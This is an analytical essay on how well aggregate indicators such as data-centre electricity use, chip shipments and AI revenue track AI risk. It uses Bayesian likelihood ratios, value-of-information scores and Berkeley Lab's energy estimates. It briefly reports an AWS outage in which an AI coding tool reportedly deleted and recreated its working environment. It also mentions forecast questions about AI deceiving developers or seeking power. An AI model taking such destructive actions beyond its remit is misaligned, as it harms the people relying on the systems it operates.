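# What attribution-free proxy indicators miss when tracking AI risk trends

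## What is an attribution-free indicator, and why do forecasters use one?

An attribution-free indicator measures an observable total, without judging whether AI caused it. People who track AI risks use such totals because they cannot observe the dangers directly, or cannot observe them until it is too late to act. The main ones are data centre electricity use, exports and sales of AI chips, and the number of AI incidents in public databases. A dashboard shows several of them together, with a warning level for each.

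The idea is easiest to see next to its opposite. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 24 AI experts and skilled forecasters and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions about AI risk. One of them, PV50, turns on whether an AI system will, before 2050, cause at least 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion of economic damage within a year, in an incident that later analyses cannot put down entirely to human error or malice. (PV50 also has a second condition, about whether a leading researcher thinks that people will soon be able to read the inner workings of the largest models.)

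By comparison, Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a question called *Will US datacenter electricity demand exceed 6% of total US electricity*. It settles as Yes if, by 31 March 2027, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) or the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes data showing a 2026 share above 6%. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimates the present share at about 4–5%. Settling the question requires, at most, dividing one published number by another.

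### What it takes to assign a cause

PV50 does not specify who will carry out the later analyses or what happens if two of them disagree. Other questions in the same set leave attribution to a panel. HS40 concerns a large company that causes $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths, and experts must conclude that the harm would not have happened without the company's AI systems. CX50 concerns more than a million deaths from AI, and experts must rule on whether the people nominally in control intended them. Experts must then also find, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. For human extinction, the outcome all these questions lead to, McCaslin and colleagues used a "but for" test, under which AI counts as the cause if the event would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the preceding year. That definition is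 reasonable, but applying it requires judging what would have happened without that involvement, which nobody can observe.

An outage at Amazon shows how people can disagree about whether AI caused an incident. In December 2025, part of the company's cloud-computing service failed for 13 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let an AI coding tool named Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error and called the tool's involvement a coincidence. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, gives Amazon's explanation but still classes the outage as an AI incident. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's internal documents about a series of outages at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes"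 as a factor, but that the reference to AI disappeared before the meeting they were prepared for.

If that December outage had cost a billion dollars, PV50 would have been very hard to settle, because Amazon's analysis attributes the outage entirely to human error and the OECD's does not. Neither organization disputes that it lasted 13 hours, so an indicator based on hours of cloud downtime would have recorded the same number whichever was right about Kiro's role.

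### The case for totals

The most obvious advantage of a question about a total is that it takes little work to settle. Good Judgment Open's *How much net electricity will the US generate in 2026* mentions the growth of AI infrastructure as a reason for interest, but the answer is a single line at the bottom of an EIA table, which showed about 4,304 terawatt-hours for 2024. By contrast, Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) is about the biggest data centre planned in the United States, and its rules specify a chart on the research group Epoch AI's website, the chart's settings and the hour at which someone will check it.

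Questions without such a source are harder to resolve. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert resolve 100 questions on current affairs by hand. Each took 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. They also put the share of questions that Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform, has had to annul at about 8%. Published totals avoid only some of this trouble. Three questions in the hand-checked sample needed annulment, all because of missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and for the other two, the sources allowed by the rules did not publish what the question needed. A question that relies on one official table carries the same risk. The Manifold rules include a clause for when neither named body has published in time.

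Totals also have a past record, which one-off disasters lack. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) used such records for Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wanted to follow "U.S.-China tensions", which nobody can measure directly, so they tracked four series instead, covering trade, visas, public opinion and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. For each, they projected the past trend forward and looked for departures from it. Trade between the two countries in 2019 was $109 billion below the projection. The projection's 95% confidence interval, based on past variation, was $71 billion wide, so the shortfall was about 1.5 times the whole expected range. Page and colleagues proposed watching dozens of such series as a warning system that would prompt policymakers to reconsider their strategy even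 if they disagreed about where events were heading.

Experts on AI risk also suggest such indicators. The set that contains PV50 has a question on whether the combined speed of the world's ten fastest supercomputers will grow more than a hundredfold in a year, and another on whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years until 2030. A third question lists several possible signs that social institutions are in decline, including a doubling of riots and violence against civilians worldwide from the 2022 level, which would count without anyone having to show that AI started any of the riots.

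### Alarms, true and false

The *target risk* is the danger that an indicator stands for, such as large-scale misuse of AI systems or loss of control over them. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for settling a forecasting question. A *leading indicator* moves before the danger arrives, as chip purchases do before a model is trained. A *lagging indicator* moves afterwards, as a death toll does. The *alert threshold* is the level at which a dashboard raises an alarm, such as the 6% in the Manifold question. Once a threshold is set, four outcomes are possible.

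| | Indicator crosses the threshold (Y) | Indicator stays below it (not Y) |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger is here or near (E)** | Correct alarm | Missed alarm |
| **Danger is not near (not E)** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, has proposed a test of accuracy that fits this table. Let E be the occurrence, or near occurrence, of some important event, and let Y mean that the indicator has reached its target. An accurate indicator has

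P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1,

where P(Y | E) is the probability of Y given that E is true. If P(Y | E) is 0.7, the indicator misses three dangers in ten. If P(not Y | not E) is 0.7, it gives a false alarm in three quiet periods out of ten.

An indicator must meet both conditions, because either one alone is trivial to satisfy. A threshold so low that the series is always above it gives a P(Y | E) of exactly 1 but is uninformative. A threshold that no series could reach never produces a false alarm. Between those extremes, raising the threshold on a given series reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

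Dafoe lists clear specification as a separate requirement, meaning that the target should be unambiguous and publicly observable, so that nobody can later dispute whether the indicator reached it. An attribution-free indicator meets this requirement almost by definition, but its accuracy has to be demonstrated case by case.

### How a clear question goes wrong

In their 2019 post series *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber released a database of 76 questions about AI progress and described the problems they ran into while writing them. Two of those problems make a question fail Dafoe's test even when it is precisely worded.

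*Spurious resolution* happens when an unusual case fits a question's wording but not its intention. Suppose the question is whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024. If the United States had taken over General Motors to rescue its car factories, the answer would have been Yes, a false alarm on a dashboard, because General Motors had a research division for self-driving cars.

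*Trivial pathways* are harder to spot because nothing strange has to happen. In these cases, most of the uncertainty about the answer comes from a cause unrelated to the one of interest. The database's example is the date by which an AI agent will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human without hard-coded knowledge. Few people enter the yearly competition, so the date depends almost entirely on whether a team with enough money and skill decides to take part, rather than, as a forecaster might expect, on how quickly machines learn to reason about physics. AI systems elsewhere could therefore learn to reason about physics years before an agent reaches the Angry Birds milestone.

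For cases like this, Terraform and Goldhaber set up a council of AI researchers who could judge whether someone could have built a given system, even if nobody did. The council reintroduces the expert judgement that an attribution-free indicator is meant to avoid.

Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a trade-off between ambiguous questions, which leave room for argument, and misaligned ones, where the letter of the rules departs from their spirit. The standard advice, which Gil repeats from Metaculus, is to use numbers that a reliable public source publishes regularly. This addresses ambiguity but not misalignment. In one of Gil's examples, traders bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, under rules that accepted confirmation only from the US Department of Defense. The launch took place, but the Department declined to confirm the details,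 so the rules as written settled the question incorrectly as No.

The questions experts choose to ask show signs of this trade-off. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a December 2023 list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, rates each question's importance from one to three stars. Several three-star questions, such as the size of the largest AI training run, are resolved by the best estimate of a "resolution council". Plain totals, such as the number of new chip factories or the research spending of four semiconductor companies, get one star. The pattern is loose, since the computing power per dollar of Nvidia's newest chip gets three stars and needs no council, and the stars are only the compilers' opinion.

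Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. They propose a portfolio that mixes questions that are easy to settle but of doubtful relevance with questions that are plainly relevant but hard to settle. For the easily settled part, they recommend clusters of early-warning indicators, each with its own link to the long-run danger and as little overlap with the others as possible, since a cluster is less noisy than any one of its members. They add that this helps only if the events being tracked really are precursors of the danger. How far a given total meets that condition is measured by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster can expect the result to reduce uncertainty about the target risk.

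### Three weaknesses of a total

Even a total that is linked to the danger can be a poor warning of it, as when a household relies on its quarterly water bill to find out whether a pipe is leaking.

- *Signal dilution* is the weakening of a change in one part of a total because the other parts are much larger: a slow leak hardly shows in a bill that consists mostly of showers and laundry.
- *Confounding* is a movement in the indicator that comes from something other than the target risk: two weeks of house guests push the bill up while every pipe is sound.
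- *Lag* is the time that passes before the figure arrives: the bill comes after the quarter has ended, and by then the water may have been running under the floor for three months.

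## How much can a total tell us about a danger?

Dilution and confounding both let an indicator cross its threshold when no danger is near. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much these false alarms weaken the indicator as evidence of danger.

### From an alarm to a probability

Let E again mean that the danger is here or near, and Y that the indicator has crossed its threshold. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

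P(E | Y) / P(not E | Y) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(Y | E) / P(Y | not E)].

The first bracket is the odds of danger before the reading. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable an alarm is if the danger is near than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An indicator that passes Dafoe's test has a very high ratio, because it almost always raises an alarm when the danger is near and almost never does otherwise. The absence of an alarm has its own likelihood ratio, P(not Y | E) / P(not Y | not E), which should be well below 1.

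Suppose a danger has a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and an indicator tracks a large total, such as the electricity use of all data centres. The indicator fires 90% of the time if the danger is coming and 60% of the time if it is not, since ordinary growth in cloud computing can also push the total over the threshold. If the indicator fires, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 19, or a probability of 7.3%. If it does not fire, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, which lowers the probability to 1.3%.

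If a more accurate version of the indicator gives an alarm in only 5% of the cases without danger, the ratio for an alarm becomes 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. The odds of danger are then 18 to 19, a probability of 48.6%.

### Value of information

The likelihood ratio of an alarm doesn't measure how often the alarm sounds. An indicator that fires in one in a thousand cases of danger and one in a million cases without it has a ratio of 1,000, but it misses 999 in a thousand cases of danger. *Value of information* accounts for both possible readings, alarm and no alarm, and how probable each is.

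The calculation starts from the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far a belief has moved. If the probability of danger was p before the reading and is p′ afterwards, the divergence is

D(p′ ‖ p) = p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′) / (1 − p)].

It is zero if the belief stayed the same and positive if it moved in either direction. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The value of information (VOI) is the average divergence over the two possible readings:

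VOI = P(Y) × D(P(E | Y) ‖ P(E)) + P(not Y) × D(P(E | not Y) ‖ P(E)).

The best possible indicator would settle the question completely. Its VOI would equal the *entropy* of the target, the usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Dividing an indicator's VOI by H(p) therefore gives the share of the uncertainty that a forecaster can expect it to remove. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a study of how well AI models find informative questions, prove that this reading is correct. For any single reading,

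D(p′ ‖ p) = H(p) − H(p′) − (p′ − p) log₂[p / (1 − p)].

The last term averages out to zero because the average of p′ over the two readings is p, since a consistent forecaster cannot expect to move in a particular direction. This leaves the average fall in entropy. For a single reading, the two measures can differ widely. In their example, a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning an election from 90% to 50%. Entropy rises by 0.531 bits, as if the news had destroyed knowledge, while the divergence is 0.737 bits.

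For the diluted indicator above, the probability of an alarm is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.615. The divergence is 0.0072 bits after an alarm and 0.0292 bits after no alarm, so the VOI is 0.615 × 0.0072 + 0.385 × 0.0292 = 0.0156 bits. The entropy of a 5% danger is 0.2864 bits, so the indicator removes about 5% of the uncertainty. The sharper version removes about 52%.

| | Diluted indicator | Sharper indicator |
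|---|---|---|
| Fires if the danger is coming | 90% | 90% |
| Fires if it is not | 60% | 5% |
| Probability of an alarm | 61.5% | 9.25% |
| Danger after an alarm | 7.3% | 48.6% |
| Danger after silence | 1.3% | 0.55% |
| Divergence after an alarm | 0.0072 bits | 1.1411 bits |
| Divergence after silence | 0.0292 bits | 0.0481 bits |
| Value of information | 0.0156 bits | 0.1492 bits |
| Share of the maximum | 5.5% | 52.1% |

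Nearly three quarters of the diluted indicator's value comes from the times when it does not fire. It fires so often that an alarm is only weak evidence of danger, whereas a total that fails to grow is mildly reassuring. Catching every case of danger would not improve the indicator much. If it fired every time the danger was coming, but still 60% of the time when it was not, it would remove only about 12% of the uncertainty. Reducing false alarms matters more when a danger is improbable, because most alarms then occur when no danger is coming.

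### The conditional trees study

To use these formulas on a real indicator, someone has to supply the probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters for them in the August 2024 study that produced the 75 questions. The target outcome was human extinction from AI by 2100.

Eight superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions. The team used these ratings, and rankings by five colleagues standing in for worried experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating the probability that the answer would be Yes and the probability of extinction if it was. These two numbers and the rater's overall estimate of the probability of extinction determine the probability of extinction if the answer is No, and therefore the VOI.

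They rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews scored 1.2% of the maximum on average, nine times as much as the popular ones (p = .025, so a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in forty if the two kinds were equally informative). For questions that settle between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence is weaker (p = .10). The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because most of the interview questions had been filtered for informativeness, while the platform questions were chosen by their number of users. One of the popular questions, whether an AI could produce a full-length film on request, scored 0.00%.

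The wording of four of the questions shows which of them need a judgement about causes.

| Question | Share of the maximum | What settles it | Attribution-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale deaths, ineffectual response | 6.34% | AI causes over a million deaths, and experts rule on intent and on the world's response | No |
| Deep learning revenue | 1.68% | One of four market research firms reports that revenue at least doubled over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030 | Yes |
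| Decline in social institutions | 0.26% | Donations by the richest Americans, corruption scores or the spread of autocracy pass a set level by 2050 | Yes |
| Compute restrictions | 0.13% | Any US law before 2050 limits the computing capacity available to a person, company or project | Yes, but it is an event and not a total |

The revenue question ranked third out of 23, which is a reason not to dismiss all totals. It scored slightly higher than a question about developers shutting down an AI system that had sought power (1.59%), and well above one about an AI system deceiving its developers (0.98%). Answering either of those questions requires someone to interpret what the system did, while answering the revenue question only requires deciding which sales count as deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

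The revenue question's threshold may explain part of its score. Revenue that doubles in every two-year period from 2023 grows at least eightfold by 2029, which would be unlikely if AI stalled. The rules are looser than they look, though, since the most generous of the four firms can settle the question alone. The social institutions question is just as free of causal judgement but did much worse. The superforecasters gave it a 31% chance of a Yes, but on average a Yes would not have changed their estimate of the chance of extinction. Donations and corruption scores can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI.

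A single county's ordinance would be enough for a Yes on the restrictions question. A legal limit on computing could mean either that the danger had grown or that governments had begun to contain it. If raters expect both, the two effects cancel out.

### How far to trust the scores

With seven or eight raters per question, one person can decide a ranking. The question in second place, at 3.55%, is about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. One superforecaster gave this event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which the formula scores at 25% of the maximum. If this person had raised it to 5% instead, the score would have been about 10%. Without this rater, the question's average would have been roughly 0.5%, below the revenue question. The top score, for large-scale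 deaths, also depends on one rater's strong opinion.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the ratings as a demonstration of a method. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The revenue question's third place is therefore weak evidence, and other results from the same project weaken it further. In the quick round, two months before the main survey, every superforecaster had given the question a score of zero. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between a rater's quick and careful scores was 0.03, or almost none. A separate group of experts who were worried about AI gave the revenue question 0.64% of the maximum, fourth among the seven 2030 questions they rated.

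Those experts found early questions uninformative in general. Their average was 0.63% for questions settling by 2030 and 5.9% for those settling between 2040 and 2070, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). An early-warning dashboard has to rely on the questions that settle early.

The same eight superforecasters had already taken part in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute project. In it, 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it looked for questions that would change their minds. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects were not strong candidates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without help. For at least half of the people in each camp, at least one question was 5–10%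 or more as informative as knowing the outcome. By that standard, the diluted indicator's 5% in the worked example is respectable, and the 1.68% for revenue is low but not negligible.

Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction was 0.25%, and people have little practice telling 0.1% from 0.4%. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, one superforecaster moved from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another from 1% to 4.2%. Many raters also gave inconsistent answers at first. Their figures implied that a warning event followed by extinction was more probable than extinction itself, which is impossible, and the survey software prompted them to revise.

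It is also unclear in which direction an incident should move a risk estimate. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional trees study, was surprised that the experts thought extinction much more likely after a "warning shot" than without one. A frightening incident may show that AI is dangerous, but it could also push governments and companies to act, which would reduce the risk. Aldred added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding such incidents. A likelihood ratio reflects only what the incident shows about AI's danger unless the rater also considers how people will react to it.

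### Informativeness observed in market prices

All these scores record how much people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the raters again once the interview questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether their beliefs have changed as they predicted. Dai and colleagues, who include Ezra Karger from the conditional trees team, found a way to observe such changes on other subjects.

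The researchers took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events. For each one, they had eight AI models, since overtaken by newer ones, propose a smaller question that would resolve within a given window of up to 30 days. They then calculated the divergence between the main question's average market price in the 24 hours before the smaller one resolved and its average in the 24 hours after. The best model's questions scored 0.016 bits on average. An hour picked at random scored 0.007 bits, and the most eventful hour in each window, which nobody could have known in advance, scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than the random hour.

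The scores seem to measure something useful. When other AI models had the answers to the best model's smaller questions, their average squared error in forecasting the main questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

Small differences in a question's wording had large effects on its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. A smaller question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits, because the market price jumped when police arrested two people. A version that required a suspect to be both arrested and charged scored 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account. Similarly, crossing a threshold on a published total would add almost no information if informed people had already changed their minds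 before the total reached it.

The method lets researchers estimate the average VOI of a batch of questions but not the VOI of any one of them, because only one answer to each question ever comes true. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, so confounding is a problem here too. Finally, the method needs an active market on a question that resolves soon, so researchers cannot use it for extinction by 2100.

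### A total that experts have forecast

We can roughly apply the calculation to a real total using the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It gives expert forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which include fraud committed with and without AI. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow. The experts also forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Their median forecast is 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress.

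An alert threshold of $70 billion would match the median forecast for rapid progress, so losses would cross it about half the time if progress were rapid. The experts also give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more, which indicates the forecast's spread. If the forecast for slow progress has the same proportional spread, losses would cross the threshold about 16% of the time under slow progress, and an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of rapid progress.

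If rapid and slow progress are equally likely, with nothing in between, and cybercrime losses are related to catastrophe only through the pace of progress, the probability of catastrophe starts at 6%. It rises to about 8% if losses cross the threshold and falls to about 5% if they do not. Knowing the total removes about 0.8% of the uncertainty about catastrophe, which is less than superforecasters expected from deep learning revenue and more than they expected from most of the popular platform questions.

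A better measure of the pace of progress would improve on this, but only to a limited extent. On the same assumptions, knowing for certain whether progress had been rapid or slow would remove about 7% of the uncertainty about catastrophe. Even after rapid progress, the median expert thinks there is a 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens by 2100, and a total that tracks only the pace cannot show whether one will.

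## How much of data-centre electricity is a signal about AI?

Data centres house the computers behind websites, cloud storage, video streaming and AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports that US electricity use has risen by more than 4% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, more than in the previous 15 years. A dashboard could track that national total, the part data centres use, or the part of data-centre use that goes to AI. The narrower figures are more closely related to the dangers AI might pose, but they are harder to obtain.

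### Dilution in numbers

If a total T is the sum of parts X₁, X₂ and so on, its change is the sum of their changes. Dividing by T gives

ΔT / T = (X₁ / T) × (ΔX₁ / X₁) + (X₂ / T) × (ΔX₂ / X₂) + …

A total's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by each part's starting share. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centres accounted for 21.9% of the country's metered electricity at the start of 2025. They used 9.9% more that year, while all other customers used 1.6% more. The weighted average is 0.219 × 9.9% + 0.781 × 1.6% = 3.4%, which matches the actual growth in the total.

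EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts data centres at about 4–5% of US electricity use and AI at 15–25% of data-centre use. If the AI load doubled and nothing else changed, data-centre electricity use would rise by 15–25%, and national use would rise by 0.6% (0.04 × 0.15) to 1.25% (0.05 × 0.25). National demand grew by 0.8% a year between 2019 and 2024, so doubling the AI load would add about as much to national use as an ordinary year's growth.

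AI's share of data-centre electricity is growing, so other uses dilute the signal less. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) already puts AI at "a few percent" of US power consumption in mid-2026.

Worldwide figures show the same weakening. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that electricity use grew by 17% in data centres and 3% overall. The IEA also estimates that use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. An earlier IEA estimate put these centres at 15% of data-centre electricity use in 2024. At that share, they contributed 0.15 × 50% = 7.5 of the 17 percentage points, and more than half of the growth came from elsewhere. If their share was 25%, they contributed about three quarters of the growth.

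Inferring AI's growth from the total is harder still. Suppose AI starts with 15% of data-centre electricity use and the total grows by 17%. If all other use grew by 5%, AI's use must have grown by 85%, but if other use grew by 12%, AI's grew by 45%. Each percentage point of error in the growth of other use produces an error of 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7 points in the estimate of AI's growth.

### The share of frontier training

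Much of the AI load has little to do with frontier models, the most capable ones. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the developers of these models use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Training any one model takes a much smaller share. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), prepared with Epoch AI, put one of the largest training runs at 100–150 megawatts (MW) and all US AI capacity at about 5,000 MW, so that run took up 2–3% of the capacity.

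| What doubles | Rise in US data-centre electricity | Rise in all US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| All AI work | 15–25% | 0.6–1.25% |
| One of the largest training runs of mid-2025 | 0.3–0.75% | 0.01–0.04% |

The second row assumes that a run's share of electricity matches its share of capacity and that the run lasts all year. Most runs are shorter, so the row probably overstates the effect.

None of these organisations has a measured figure for frontier training, and estimates for training of all kinds differ widely. Berkeley Lab, using information from the market research firm Omdia, assumes that training took about 35% of the power drawn by AI servers in 2024. In older company disclosures that EPRI collected, Google reported that training took 40% of its machine-learning energy, and Facebook reported 20%, with another 10% for experiments. OpenAI's projected computing budget for 2024 had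 $3 billion for training, $2 billion for running models and $1 billion for research.

Even a meter on final training runs could mislead, because it could record a fall while a developer's total research computing grew. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small fraction of the computing that developers use for research and development. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although its total research computing probably grew.

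Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. Spending doesn't directly measure electricity use, but one company's spending can evidently quadruple in a year while total data-centre electricity use grows much more slowly.

### How Berkeley Lab estimates the total

The US total for data-centre electricity is estimated rather than read off meters. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the June 2026 update of Berkeley Lab's estimate, builds the total up from individual machines in four steps.

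1. They buy market research on shipments of servers and AI chips. It shows just over seven million AI chips in 2024. The analysts who compile it partly work backwards, dividing estimated revenue by an average price.
2. They add each year's shipments to the machines already running and remove those that have reached the end of an assumed lifetime, which is five years for AI servers.
3. They estimate the average power of each type of server: utilisation × operating power + (1 − utilisation) × idle power. Utilisation is how hard a server works over the year, as a share of its maximum. They assume 80% for training. For inference, the running of finished models, they assume a level that reaches 20% in 2030. An idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, the maximum in its specification.
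4. They multiply average power by the number of machines and the 8,760 hours in a year, add storage and networking equipment, and scale the result up for cooling and electrical losses. In 2024, the average data centre used 1.45 units of electricity for every unit that reached its computing equipment.

Suppose a server has a rated power of 10 kilowatts (kW) and draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. At 80% utilisation, it averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 kW. At 20%, it averages 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 kW, and half of that comes from time spent idle.

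Very little measurement supports the utilisation figures. Berkeley Lab's previous edition, from December 2024, assumed 40% utilisation for inference. Industry experts then told the team that the true level was probably much lower, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle the rest of the day. A laboratory measurement supports the 20% figure for idle power, but some experts suggested that it could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres.

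Because the estimate assumes a level of utilisation, it cannot reflect changes in how heavily people use AI servers. If everyone, including criminals, used the existing servers twice as much, real electricity use would rise, but the estimate would stay the same until the modellers revised the assumption. The estimate also depends on chip shipments, so a dashboard that showed both would count some of the same data twice. Karger and colleagues recommend indicators that overlap as little as possible.

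### How far the estimate moves

The update puts US data-centre use in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is at the low end of the previous edition's range, and the estimates for earlier years are also slightly lower. The main reasons were lower reported shipments of graphics chips in 2023 and 2024 and the new assumptions about inference.

The earlier estimate for 2023 was 176 TWh. In the update, use grew by 14% between 2023 and 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023, roughly 8 TWh lower. The power drawn by the largest training runs rose from 22 MW for GPT-4 in early 2023 to about 150 MW for xAI's Grok models in 2025. Even sustained all year, that increase would add only 1.1 TWh. The revision to the 2023 estimate was therefore about seven times as large as the electricity added by this growth in the largest training runs.

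The range for 2030 is much wider. Smith and colleagues change one or two assumptions at a time and then combine the lowest and highest values.

| Assumption | Data-centre use in 2030 | Difference from the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 TWh | – |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 TWh | −11% |
| 15% more custom-designed AI chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| AI servers last four years, not five | 590 TWh | −9% |
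| Idle power and inference utilisation both 30%, not 20% | 782 TWh | +21% |
| Lowest value of everything | 521 TWh | −20% |
| Highest value of everything | 843 TWh | +30% |

The largest single change comes from the idle power and utilisation of the same machines, the quantities with the weakest evidence behind them.

Errors of this size can determine whether an indicator crosses its alarm threshold. In the reference case, data-centre use grows by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 302 TWh. That would be roughly 7% of US electricity, above the 6% threshold in the Manifold question. An estimate one fifth lower would fall below the threshold. The question would still resolve unambiguously, but the answer could depend on how long a modeller assumes an idle server keeps drawing power.

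### Rival estimates and metered figures

EPRI's estimate for 2024 is 177–192 TWh, which is close to Berkeley Lab's. But *Powering Intelligence*, a summary of EPRI's work by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, includes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out, so the gap would be wider if both used the same definition. Smith and colleagues compare several organisations' estimates for 2023 and find that they range from about 150 to 200 TWh. That spread is about twice the growth Smith and colleagues estimate for 2024.

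Forecasts for 2030 differ more. EPRI expects between 380 and 790 TWh, depending on how many planned data centres are built. Its new projections are about 60% higher than its 2024 projections. In 2025 the IEA projected about 430 TWh for the United States, a third below Berkeley Lab's reference case, although the two used broadly similar methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments.

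Ireland's figures are much more accurate because its statisticians use metered consumption. Revisions to the quarterly figures are tiny. The Central Statistics Office's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025) gave 1,829 gigawatt-hours for the last quarter of 2024, and the next release gave 1,830. The statisticians still have to use some judgement, because the source data do not label data centres. They identify the centres by searching for known operators' names, reading industry reports and checking what the heaviest users do.

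Yet Irish data-centre electricity use would have been a poor guide to AI. By 2025 data centres used 23% of the country's metered electricity, so changes in their consumption were less diluted in the national total than in America. But their consumption grew by 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and only 10% in each of the next two years. Growth thus slowed by two thirds in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, for reasons other than a pause in AI.

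### Why electricity and AI move apart

Efficiency is probably the most serious confounder. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, a 50% rise in electricity use at AI-focused data centres would have powered about 15 times as many tasks. But the mix has shifted towards video generation, reasoning and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Electricity is therefore a weak measure of *exposure*, the amount of use over which harm could occur, because the same rise could come from many short chats or from far fewer long jobs by agents, and these carry different risks.

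Efficiency gains also weaken the link between electricity use and capability. EPRI finds that the computing used to train the largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, while their power demand has only slightly more than doubled each year. Better chips and longer training runs account for the difference. Better methods can weaken the link further by reducing the computing needed for a given capability. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew attention for training models with about a tenth of the computing that similarly capable American models had needed. A dangerous capability developed this way would add very little to total electricity use.

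A change in what servers do can even move electricity use in the wrong direction. In the example above, a server that switches from training to inference goes from 6.8 to 3.2 kW, so its electricity use falls by more than half just as its owner releases the finished model to the public. But the end of a training run won't necessarily show up as a drop, because operators immediately use the expensive chips for something else.

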